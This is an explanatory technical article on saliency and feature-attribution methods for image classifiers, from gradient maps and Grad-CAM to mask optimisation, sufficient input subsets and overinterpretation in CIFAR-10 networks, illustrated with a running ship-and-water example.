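# Using saliency analysis to test what a vision model has learned and where it fails

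## What a saliency map is and what it can be used to test

A saliency map is an array of numbers that gives the importance of each pixel or region of an image to one chosen output of a computer vision model. Researchers usually display it as a heat map laid over the image, and many call it feature attribution. The best-known methods for deep networks date from 2013 onwards and were developed around convolutional networks, which pass an image through stacked layers of small learned filters. Researchers use saliency maps mainly for diagnosis, because a model can score well on a test set by means that fail elsewhere, and its accuracy alone does not reveal this.

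Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs with labels such as "ship", "lorry" and "bridge", and nearly every ship in the collection is afloat. A classifier that responds to hulls and masts would do about as well on further photographs from that collection as one that responds to open water, but the two would give different answers for a ship in dry dock or an empty sea. Water is a spurious feature here, meaning that it predicts the label in the data at hand but is not part of what the label means. A saliency map can give reason to suspect that a model depends on water before the model is tested on a ship in dry dock, but the map alone can't confirm it.

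### Class scores and the definition of a map

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values, and returns one real number $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ that it knows. This number is the logit of the class. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities:

$$P_c(x)=\frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_{k}\exp S_k(x)}$$

The term "class score" covers both the logit and the probability, which can respond differently to the same change in an image. If the logits are 4 for ship, 2 for bridge and 0 for lorry, the softmax gives the ship a probability of 0.87. If covering a girder in the background then lowers the bridge logit to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, the ship's probability rises to 0.96. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* because a class's probability can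 rise just because the logits of other classes fall.

Saturation is another reason to analyze the logit rather than the probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe an output that passes through a sigmoid, the two-class relative of the softmax, and so cannot exceed 1. A single input of 100 contributes 0.5, the rise from the sigmoid's resting value of 0.5 to 1. If a second, redundant input of 100 is added, each contributes 0.25 to the output but still contributes 100 to the logit. However, users of the classifier act on probabilities, and several well-known methods track them, so any result about a class score needs to state whether the score is a logit or a probability.

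*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function $\Phi$ that takes a predictor $f$ and an image $x$ and returns one real number for each input variable. Because $f$ stands for a single output, choosing $f$ includes choosing the class. A saliency map therefore depends on the image, the model and the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The Grad-CAM map covers the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation, an altered form of the gradient method, gave nearly identical pictures for the two classes, so it is a poor guide to either.

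In vision research, "saliency map" also has an older meaning, a map that predicts which parts of an image will draw people's eyes. This kind of map doesn't involve a classifier. A bright orange lifebuoy might dominate the gaze map of a harbour scene but have no effect on a classifier's ship logit.

### How the standard methods compute one

The input gradient is among the earliest methods for deep networks. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the logit with respect to every pixel value, at the image in question, and take absolute values (for a colour image, the largest of the three channels):

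$$M_{\text{grad}}(x)=\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

A gradient saliency map measures how strongly the logit responds to a very small change in each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues motivate the method with a linear classifier, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ shows the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is roughly linear close to any one image, so its gradient there should indicate pixel importance as $w$ does.

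In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use the same example to criticize the method. The gradient of $w\cdot x+b$ is $w$ for every $x$, so every image gets the same map, and the map can't show which parts of a particular image mattered to its score. Suppose $x$ has two entries, the amount of hull and the amount of water, with weights 1 and 3 and no bias. A ship in dry dock, $x=(2,0)$, scores 2, all of it from the hull. A ship at sea, $x=(1,2)$, scores 7, of which 6 comes from the water. The gradient is $(1,3)$ in both cases. It correctly describes the classifier, since a little water would raise the score a lot, but it is useless for explaining the score of the dry-dock photograph, which contains no water. Fong and Vedaldi argue that this problem is smaller for non-linear networks but doesn't disappear, and that it may explain why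 gradient maps highlight areas with no obvious content.

Multiplying the gradient by the input repairs the linear case:

$$M_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and the two ships now get $(2,0)$ and $(1,6)$. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The result therefore depends on which colour zero represents. If zero means black, the pixels of a black hull get no importance, however much the network depends on them. Many networks first subtract an average colour from the image, in which case pixels of that colour get no importance instead.

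Both methods also fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input, $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it took from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the image itself:

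$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. The method therefore measures each pixel's share of the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. In practice, it takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

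Attribution methods can satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assign the whole change to $x_1$. The Shapley method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be added, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between these answers is somewhat subjective. Other paths from baseline to image also satisfy completeness and yield different maps. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, still treat integrated gradients as a standard tool, but they say the straight-line path causes much of the speckle in its maps and propose a path that introduces coarse structure first. They add that the axioms constrain the attribution rule and not the path, and that whether one path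 describes the model better than another is an empirical question.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score without a baseline image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output neuron equal to its score and pass it backwards. Each neuron $k$ hands its relevance $R_k$ down to its inputs in proportion to what each of them fed into it:

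$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}}\,R_k$$

with $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight from $i$ to $k$. The relevances in every layer sum to the same total, and a pixel's final value measures its share of the score, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against. Bach and colleagues warn that this conservation rule admits poor solutions too. One can split a linear classifier's score so that every input has the same sign as the total, which makes evidence against the class impossible by construction. They accordingly present the method as a set of constraints that several algorithms can meet. For networks built from piecewise linear units such as ReLUs, Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the formula above reduces to gradient times input, provided the biases count in the denominator. In that form it has the same blind spots.

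Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern is present. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the logit over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get a weight, then add up the weighted grids and discard negative values:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{\text{GC}}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

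The map shows where patterns occur that, on average, raise the logit. The method drops negative values because they tend to belong to other classes in the picture. The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network studied, and software stretches it to the size of the image. A blob over the bow of a ship may be smooth because of this stretching, and it cannot show whether the anchor or the paint affected the logit.

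Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Cover a region $R$, run the classifier again and record the drop:

$$M_{\text{occ}}(R)=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }R\text{ covered})$$

Occlusion measures the actual effect of removing one region while the rest stays in place. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class, to find out whether the network located the object or merely used its surroundings, as in the ship example. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture remained visible, the top class became "tennis ball". They concluded that the model does locate objects. The published demonstration consists of three photographs, so beyond those three it provides little evidence about the network's thousand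 classes. The method is also slow, since every position of the square requires a run of the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave very similar maps with a small fraction of the computation.

### Sensitivity, sufficiency and need

People use the same heat map to answer three questions that can have different answers: where changes to the image would affect the output, which part of the image would be enough to produce it, and which part is necessary for it.

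A sufficient subset is a set of pixels, regions or named parts that keeps the class score above a chosen threshold when everything else is removed. A necessary subset is one whose removal brings the score below the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi treat finding them as two separate problems, a "preservation game" and a "deletion game", and solve each by optimising a mask over the image.

A toy classifier shows that a saliency map can assign zero to a feature that is sufficient for the label. Suppose the classifier scores a photograph by taking the larger of two numbers, hull and water, and labels it a ship if the score is above 0.5. A photograph with hull 1 and water 0.9 scores 1. Either feature alone would keep the score above the threshold, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. The gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline all give 1 for the hull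 and 0 for the water, while occlusion gives 0.1 for the hull and 0 for the water. All four methods give water zero, yet the classifier would still label an empty sea a ship. If the score were the smaller of the two numbers, hull and water would both be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

Those maps are all correct, but each shows only the effect of changing one thing in the original photograph. This does not reveal the model's dependence on a feature when another feature can support the same output. Finding that dependence requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the image, such as blurring, deleting or inserting an object, to see how the output responds. Here, the intervention has to remove the hull and keep the water.

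Removing part of an image means replacing its pixels with something else. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur, and they argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on the meaning of the change made to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that when a test scrambles pixels, the score may drop only because the network saw nothing like the altered image in training. Covering the sea around a ship with a grey rectangle raises the same problem, because the result doesn't look like a real photograph of a ship out of water. Painting a quay over the water takes more work but gives a clearer answer.

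### From one map to a claim about the model

The claim that a model has learned to recognise ships by water covers many images, most of which the model has not yet been shown. Fong and Vedaldi make such claims exact by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's response. They measure the rule's faithfulness by how often it is wrong, on average, over some distribution of images. A rule based on water predicts "ship" for an empty sea and something else for a ship in dry dock, while a rule based on the hull predicts the opposite. The two rules nearly always agree on ordinary photographs of ships, so a thousand more of these would hardly help to tell which rule is right, and a proper test needs images on which the rules disagree.

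A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model's output depends on, whether or not it looks sensible. Fel gives the example of a classifier that recognises cats by the grass around them. A map that highlights the grass is accurate, but it would score poorly on a measure that rewards overlap with the cat. Conversely, a map for a ship image may centre on the hull and look right but be unfaithful. When a map looks odd, either the model or the saliency method may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical check they could think of could distinguish these faults from side effects of altering the image.

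A saliency map can suggest a hypothesis to test, as an example from Fong and Vedaldi shows. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", their method marked a spoon, although one would expect it to mark the jar full of sauce. They edited the photograph by hand and found that hiding the spoon lowered the softmax probability more than hiding the jar. They then looked through the chocolate sauce pictures in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train the network, and these seemed to contain more spoons than jars. The edit confirms that the network relied on the spoon in that one photograph. It is a reasonable guess that the network learned to treat spoons as a sign of chocolate sauce in general, but they did not test this across the class.

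To test such a guess, researchers collect maps for many images of a class and look for regions that recur. From these they form a falsifiable hypothesis, for instance that the ship logit falls when a quay replaces the water. They then make that change to a set of photographs, along with the opposite change, putting water behind a lorry. They also test the maps for faithfulness, since a map that would look the same for an untrained network is no evidence about a trained one. If the fault is real, they repair it, perhaps by adding ships on land to the training set. They then repeat the interventions on the new model and collect new maps, because it may now depend on the sky instead of the water.

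## Finding the part of an image that a classification depends on

A method that looks for a sufficient or necessary subset of an image has to search combinations of pixels, because some pixels are interchangeable and others matter only in combination. An image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ subsets, so no method can check them all. Some methods use gradient descent to adjust a mask until it preserves or sharply lowers the class score, while others delete pixels or regions greedily. The results depend on the search, the threshold and what replaces the removed pixels.

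### One image, several correct answers

Suppose a photograph of a ship has four patches. A shows the funnel, B the anchor, C the hull and D a cloud. A classifier outputs "ship" if C is visible or if A and B are both visible, and D has no effect. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore $\{C\}$ and $\{A,B\}$, where "minimal" means that the output changes if the subset loses any of its patches. Changing the output for the whole photograph requires removing C and either A or B, so the minimal necessary subsets are $\{A,C\}$ and $\{B,C\}$. More generally, as long as extra patches never lower the score, a necessary subset has to overlap with every sufficient subset. Otherwise, removing it would leave a sufficient subset intact and the output would not change.

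Removing any single patch does not change the classification. The hull is still visible without A or B, and the funnel and anchor are still visible without C. Occluding one patch at a time therefore gives all four patches a score of zero, so the hull, which is enough for the label by itself, gets the same score as the irrelevant cloud.

The Shapley method, which averages over all orders, does better. It assigns 2/3 to C, 1/6 each to A and B, and nothing to D. However, a classifier that added up these amounts to get its score would have the same map, even though A and B together would give it only a third of the full score. A map with one number per patch cannot show that A and B together are enough for the full score but neither has any effect without the other.

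*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes structured attention graphs, which display several sufficient subsets of the same image and show what happens when one or two patches are removed from each. For the ship, the graph would start from $\{C\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ and show the score collapsing when either A or B is removed from the pair. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a study in which people predicted how a network would respond to partly covered images. The graphs raised their average accuracy from 57% to 86%. Heat maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS, a mask-optimisation method, made no significant difference. Average accuracy was slightly lower with them than with no explanation, perhaps because they drew attention to a single subset. The study used images with several explanations, so it doesn't show how much the graphs help when there is only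 one.

### Deletion and preservation

Fong and Vedaldi search for these subsets with a mask $m$ that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it, and values in between change it partly. If $x_m$ is the image after this edit, the deletion game is

$$m^*=\arg\min_m\ \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+P_c(x_m)$$

The term $\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$ adds up how much of the image the mask removes, and $P_c(x_m)$ is the softmax probability that the class still has afterwards. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of removing more. The preservation game charges for what the mask keeps and rewards a high probability:

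$$m^*=\arg\min_m\ \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-P_c(x_m)$$

On the four-patch photograph, an ideal search would end at $\{A,C\}$ or $\{B,C\}$ in the deletion game and at $\{C\}$ in the preservation game.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines the two targets without a size penalty. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest one whose removal prevents it. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region contains little more than part of one seal's face, with its whiskers. The classifier gives it a probability of more than 90% for "seal", although a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The destroying region is much larger because it has to include all the evidence for seals.

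They look for one region that does both jobs, by minimising

$$L(m)=\lambda_1\text{TV}(m)+\lambda_2\text{AV}(m)-\log P_c(x_m)+\lambda_3P_c(x_{1-m})^{\lambda_4}$$

Here $\text{TV}$ measures how rough the mask is, and $\text{AV}$ is its average value, which reflects its size. The logarithmic term penalises a region that cannot support the class alone, and the last term penalises evidence left outside the region. On the four patches, this objective selects $\{A,C\}$ or $\{B,C\}$. Either result leaves out one of $A$ and $B$, even though it could have replaced the other.

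Optimising a mask for each image usually takes more than a hundred steps. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network to produce masks in a single pass, at more than a hundred images per second. When trained only with correct labels, this network learned to ignore the requested class and mask the dominant object. They therefore supplied a false class 30% of the time and penalised any mask that wasn't empty in those cases. The resulting masks follow the outlines of objects closely. However, whichever classifier is being explained, the masking network contains a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, so some of that precision may come from what the ResNet-50 has learned about objects and not from the classifier.

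### Masks that exploit artefacts

An optimiser can lower a class score without hiding anything a person would count as evidence. When Fong and Vedaldi ran the deletion game on a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim, and the network, GoogLeNet, no longer recognised the image. In another photograph, the mask added sharp artefacts to the sky and left intact the pole it should have deleted. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that makes almost invisible changes to a picture of a tabby cat but still makes the classification fail. Such masks reveal a real weakness of the network, but they don't show which part of the cat it normally uses.

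To make these solutions harder to find, Fong and Vedaldi extend the deletion objective:

$$\min_m\ \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[P_c(x^\tau_m)\big]$$

The middle term is a total-variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta=3$, a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty, while four steps of a quarter add only $4\times(1/4)^3=1/16$. The term therefore penalises soft edges less than fine swirls.

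The last term applies jitter by averaging the probability over images $x^\tau$, which are shifted randomly by a few pixels relative to the mask. A mask pattern that fools the network only at one exact alignment therefore lowers the average very little. The mask is a grid of 28 by 28 cells, enlarged eightfold and blurred, so it cannot contain detail at the scale of single pixels.

These measures reduce the problem, but Dabkowski and Gal warn that artefacts can still occur. A smooth mask also can't mark scattered pixels, so if a classifier relies on them, the map will show a tidy region instead.

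### What takes the place of the removed pixels

Fong and Vedaldi tried replacing pixels with a constant colour, noise or blur. Constant colour and noise produced artefacts more easily than blur because they allow sharp contrasts between the kept and replaced pixels.

Blur avoids these contrasts but removes less evidence, especially from images with little fine detail, such as the seashores and mountains that Dabkowski and Gal mention. A blurred sea still looks much like a sea, so blurring the water around a ship is a weak test of whether the classifier depends on the water.

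The fill that replaces part of an image can also add evidence. If the fill is green, the classifier may treat it as grass and assign a higher probability to "giraffe", because giraffes often appear with grass. Dabkowski and Gal make such effects less systematic by changing the fill at random during training. Half the time they use a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise a random colour with noise.

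To evaluate their maps, they avoid a fill altogether. They cut out the tightest rectangle around the salient region, resize it and give it to the classifier. If the rectangle covers a share $a$ of the image and the class has probability $p$ on the crop, the measure is

$$s(a,p)=\log\max(a,0.05)-\log p$$

with lower values for small crops that keep a high probability. A quarter of the image at a probability of 0.9 gives about $-1.28$. Cropping has side effects of its own, since it enlarges the object, can change its proportions and keeps everything else inside the rectangle.

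An image generator could fill the gap more naturally, but it might restore the evidence that the edit was meant to remove. Generators add what usually surrounds the visible part, so one will probably paint water around a hull. No fill is neutral, so anyone who claims that some pixels are sufficient has to state what surrounded them in the test.

### Fixing the area of the mask

The deletion and preservation games balance the class score against the size and smoothness of the mask. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that these quantities have no common unit. With the earlier settings, $\lambda_1=10^{-4}$ on a grid of 784 cells, removing another 100 cells improves the objective if it lowers the probability by more than 0.01, ignoring smoothness. Nothing about the classifier justifies this choice of $\lambda_1$,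 and changing the weights changes the mask.

Their alternative is to fix the share $a$ of the image that the mask keeps and to find the mask of that size with the highest score. An extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks that reaches a chosen score $S_0$:

$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \lVert m\rVert_1=a|\Omega|}S_c(x_m),\qquad a^*=\min\{a:\ S_c(x_{m_a})\ge S_0\}$$

$|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. In the experiments, $S_c$ is the logit of a VGG16 network, and $S_0$ is the logit for the unedited image.

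To hold the area fixed, the method sorts all the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in the proportion that the target area requires. The squared distance between the two lists is added to the objective with a very large weight, so it works as a constraint rather than as a term to be traded off against the others. This penalty also pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1. To make the mask smooth, the method spreads each value of an underlying mask over its neighbourhood and takes the maximum where these spreads overlap. This keeps the centres of small regions at full strength, whereas an ordinary blur would dim them.

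An exact solution would provide a mask and also imply that every smaller mask in the smooth family falls short of $S_0$. In practice, gradient descent may miss the best mask, and Fong and colleagues computed masks for only six areas between 5% and 80%. The published values of $a^*$ are therefore the smallest of those six areas at which the computed mask reached $S_0$.

Varying the area is useful in itself. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher "porcupine" logit than keeping all of it, so some of the rest was lowering it. Removing the best 20% lowered the logit about as far as blurring the entire image. The first result contradicts the ship example's assumption that adding patches never lowers the score. In a real network, a subset of the image can be sufficient alone but not when more of the photograph is visible.

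### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search over individual features without gradients or a smoothness penalty. Their sufficient input subsets algorithm takes a score $f$, such as the probability of a class, and a threshold $\tau$ that the image's score reaches. In an image, it hides a pixel by replacing it with that pixel's average value in the data. The algorithm proceeds as follows.

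1. Hide each remaining pixel in turn, run the classifier each time, and permanently hide the pixel whose loss leaves the score highest. Repeat until no pixels remain, and record the order.
2. Start from the fully hidden image and restore pixels in reverse order until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored pixels form one sufficient subset.
3. Hide this subset and apply the same procedure to the remaining pixels to find another subset that shares no pixels with it.
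4. Stop when the remaining pixels together no longer reach $\tau$.

On the ship photograph, with a score of 1 for "ship" and 0 otherwise, the order of deletion depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. If C lasts longest, the search finds $\{C\}$, hides it, and then finds $\{A,B\}$. If C is deleted early, the search finds $\{A,B\}$ first and then $\{C\}$. In both cases only the cloud remains, and the search stops.

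Backward selection continues to the last pixel even after the score has dropped below $\tau$, because the score can rise back to $\tau$ as more pixels are removed. Stopping at the first drop could miss a much smaller subset. Working backwards also helps with features that raise the score only in combination. In a forward search from an empty image, adding the funnel or the anchor alone would not raise the score.

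Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single pixel from a subset found in this way brings the score below the threshold $\tau$. A smaller sufficient subset may still exist, because a greedy search doesn't try most combinations of pixels. They also prove that hiding all the subsets together brings the score below $\tau$, provided that some pixels remain. The union of the subsets is therefore necessary, though often not minimal. For the ship, the union is $\{A,B,C\}$, which has one patch more than needed.

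Requiring subsets to share no pixels keeps their number manageable, but it can cause the algorithm to miss alternatives. Suppose another classifier outputs "ship" if A and B are visible or if B and C are. The algorithm might find $\{A,B\}$ and hide both patches. C and D cannot reach the threshold without B, so the search ends without reporting $\{B,C\}$.

The choice of fill matters here too. Carter and colleagues found that replacing features with zeros affected predictions more than replacing them with their averages, while sampling replacement values from the data gave roughly the same results as using averages. If the average image already reaches $\tau$, the algorithm returns nothing, because the classifier would make that decision without any evidence from the image.

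Finding one subset in an image of $p$ pixels takes $p+(p-1)+\dots+1=p(p+1)/2$ runs of the classifier, which is $O(p^2)$. That is about 525,000 runs for a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image and about 4 billion for a 299 by 299 ImageNet photograph. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) made the search feasible at the larger size with two approximations. They rank all the pixels with one gradient instead of testing each pixel separately, and they hide $k$ pixels per round instead of one.

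Let $M_i=1$ mean that pixel $i$ is hidden and $M_i=0$ that it is visible, with images normalised so that the average colour is zero. The gradient with respect to the mask is then

$$\frac{\partial f(x\odot(1-M))}{\partial M_i}=-x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}_i},\qquad \tilde{x}=x\odot(1-M)$$

summed over the three colour channels. This is gradient times input with the sign reversed. Each round hides the $k$ visible pixels with the largest values, meaning those whose loss should reduce the probability least or even raise it, and then computes a new gradient on the partly hidden image. One subset takes $O(p/k)$ gradient evaluations. With $k=100$, that is about 900 for an ImageNet photograph, and ten graphics processors found one subset for each of 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

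The batched version still finds sufficient subsets, because it checks the actual probability as it restores pixels, but they may be larger than those from the exhaustive search. A gradient predicts the effect of changing a pixel slightly, not of hiding it completely, and ranking pixels separately ignores interactions among the hundred removed together. The gradient can also be close to zero when the probability is close to 1, and then it ranks pixels poorly. Integrated gradients was developed to address this same problem of flat functions.

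Neither version of the algorithm favours connected regions or recognisable parts, so both can detect when a classifier relies on scattered pixels that people cannot interpret, as they did for models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### A mask with a three-part fill

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to the preservation game with a method called SEAMS. It optimises a mask so that the edited image produces nearly the same output as the original. The edited image combines three sources:

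$$\tilde{x}=m\odot x+d\odot x_{\text{dist}}+b\odot x_{\text{blur}},\qquad d=\min(1-m,\alpha),\quad b=1-m-d$$

The mask $m$ keeps original pixels. Where the mask is zero, a blend of two altered copies of the photograph replaces them, with weight $\alpha$ on the distractor $x_{\text{dist}}$ and $1-\alpha$ on the blurred copy $x_{\text{blur}}$. The distractor is made by applying strong random rotations, swirls, colour changes and cut-outs, and the blurred copy by heavy blurring. The blur keeps the coarse layout and limits artefacts. The distractor adds conflicting content to the removed areas, so the mask can't succeed just because blurring leaves some colours and textures visible.

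The search then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\big\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x}))-g(x)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\alpha$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve and $\mathcal{A}$ applies random crops, rotations and colour changes. Like jitter, these changes penalise masks that work only for one exact version of the image. The number $\alpha$ also serves as the mask's budget. SEAMS scales the mask values to an average of $\alpha$ and then cuts off anything above 1, so a higher value in one region means lower values elsewhere. The output $g$ can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations. With a class probability, the mask depends on the class, as a photograph of ice cream with chocolate sauce demonstrates.

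In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest by interpolation with added noise. With SEAMS, a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, gave the correct class an average probability of 74.2%. The best competing method reached 56.4%, and extremal perturbations reached 23.7%. When they instead removed the highest-ranked pixels first, three other methods lowered the same network's probability more than SEAMS did. This is expected, because SEAMS looks for one sufficient subset of pixels and ignores any others. In photographs with several strawberries or apples, its mask often covers only one or a few of them.

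The masks also depend on the fill used to find them. Over ten images, the average class probability was 0.93 with a blurred surround and 0.68 with a grey one. For a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.34, so the network evidently relied partly on the blurred surround. Trędowicz and colleagues accept this limit and describe the marked pixels as sufficient only together with the composite.

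They also ran SEAMS on a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. They measured the overlap of two masks as the shared area divided by the combined area. For class probabilities, masks from repeated runs on the same network had an average overlap of about 0.6, compared with 0.13 for masks from the two different networks. Random variation in the search cannot explain this gap, and they conclude that different architectures rely on different sufficient regions.

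As in the ship example, two classifiers might both accept either the hull alone or the funnel and anchor together, even if the search finds a different subset for each. A transfer test on 100 images partly supports this. With 10% of the pixels visible, ViT-S/16 gave the correct class an average probability of 58.8% on its own masks and 60.3% on those made for ConvNeXt-Tiny. ConvNeXt-Tiny did better on its own masks, with 67.7% against 53.6% on those made for ViT-S/16. Randomly scattered pixels still gave 51.6% for ViT-S/16 and 43.9% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, because interpolation can reconstruct much of an image from evenly scattered pixels. The search does find different pixels for the two networks, but the low overlap does not mean that either network is unable to use the other's evidence.

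### Searching over regions

Another way to save computation is to search over regions instead of pixels. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, divide each ImageNet photograph into 50 regions of similar neighbouring pixels and rank them. The objective for a set of regions $X$ rewards sufficiency and necessity together:

$$F(X)=f(X\text{ visible})+1-f(X\text{ removed})$$

An ordinary greedy search adds the region that raises $F$ most and then tests all the remaining regions again, so the number of tests grows with the square of the number of regions.

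PhaseWin avoids most of this retesting. Each phase begins by testing every remaining region and accepting the best one. The algorithm then shortlists regions whose gain is a large enough fraction of the best gain, discards those with a very small gain, and leaves the rest for the next phase. After that, it retests only a window of 16 regions at the top of the shortlist, and starts a new phase when their gains become too small.

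Gu and colleagues measured how quickly the class probability rises as regions appear in ranked order. Across three networks, with 5,000 correctly classified photographs for each, PhaseWin averaged 95% of the greedy search's result with 52% of its model evaluations. On an object-detection task with 50 regions, it needed 537 evaluations instead of 2,549.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to the number of regions. The detection results do not confirm this. When the number of regions doubled from 50 to 100, PhaseWin needed over five times as many evaluations (2,853), while the greedy search needed about four times as many. The window was also twice as wide in the larger test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of regions.

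The proof assumes that, apart from a small remainder, a region adds less the more evidence the set already contains. Gu and colleagues show that $F$ cannot have this property except in trivial cases, so the standard guarantee for greedy search does not apply. The ship photograph shows how the assumption can fail. At the start, C raises $F$ by 1 and the other patches add nothing. Once C is in the set, adding A raises $F$ by another 1, because removing both patches changes the output. An ordinary greedy search retests A and can find $\{A,C\}$, although it then gives B the same rank as the cloud. PhaseWin, followed exactly, would drop A and B in the first phase because their gains were zero. However, exact zeros are unlikely in a real network, and Gu and colleagues set the cut-off so low that the algorithm rarely discards a region.

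## Small pixel subsets that classifiers accept and people cannot read

A sufficient subset can consist of pixels in which people see no sign of the class. Carter and colleagues call a confident classification based on such pixels overinterpretation, and they studied it in convolutional networks that were standard in 2020. Overinterpretation differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training images and worse on the test set. A model can overinterpret and still have excellent test accuracy if the same unreadable patterns occur in both sets. The pixels in the subset keep their original colours, so overinterpretation also doesn't require an adversarial example, which is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail.

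The study shows convincingly that trained networks accept such subsets. It also claims that the subsets contain statistical signals belonging to the benchmark itself, but this claim depends on a retraining experiment with a serious weakness.

### Fifty-one pixels of a CIFAR-10 image

CIFAR-10 contains images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Carter and colleagues trained three networks on it (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16) and searched for pixel subsets that kept the softmax probability at 0.99 or more. These subsets contained, on average, between 22 and 26 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

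They then kept only the 51 pixels (5%) of each test image that backward selection removed last, and replaced the rest with the average colour. ResNet20 classified 92.48% of these images correctly, compared with 92.52% of the full images. The other two networks lost less than half a percentage point. All three were slightly more confident on the subsets than on the full images. When the 51 pixels were chosen at random instead, their accuracy was about 10%, which is chance.

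The equal accuracy is partly a result of the method. Backward selection is meant to preserve the class that the network predicted for the full image, so a successful search reproduces the network's mistakes along with its correct answers. The search also has more than $10^{86}$ possible subsets to choose from, since it keeps 51 pixels out of 1,024. Even so, it was not obvious that nearly every image would have a subset this small that the network accepts.

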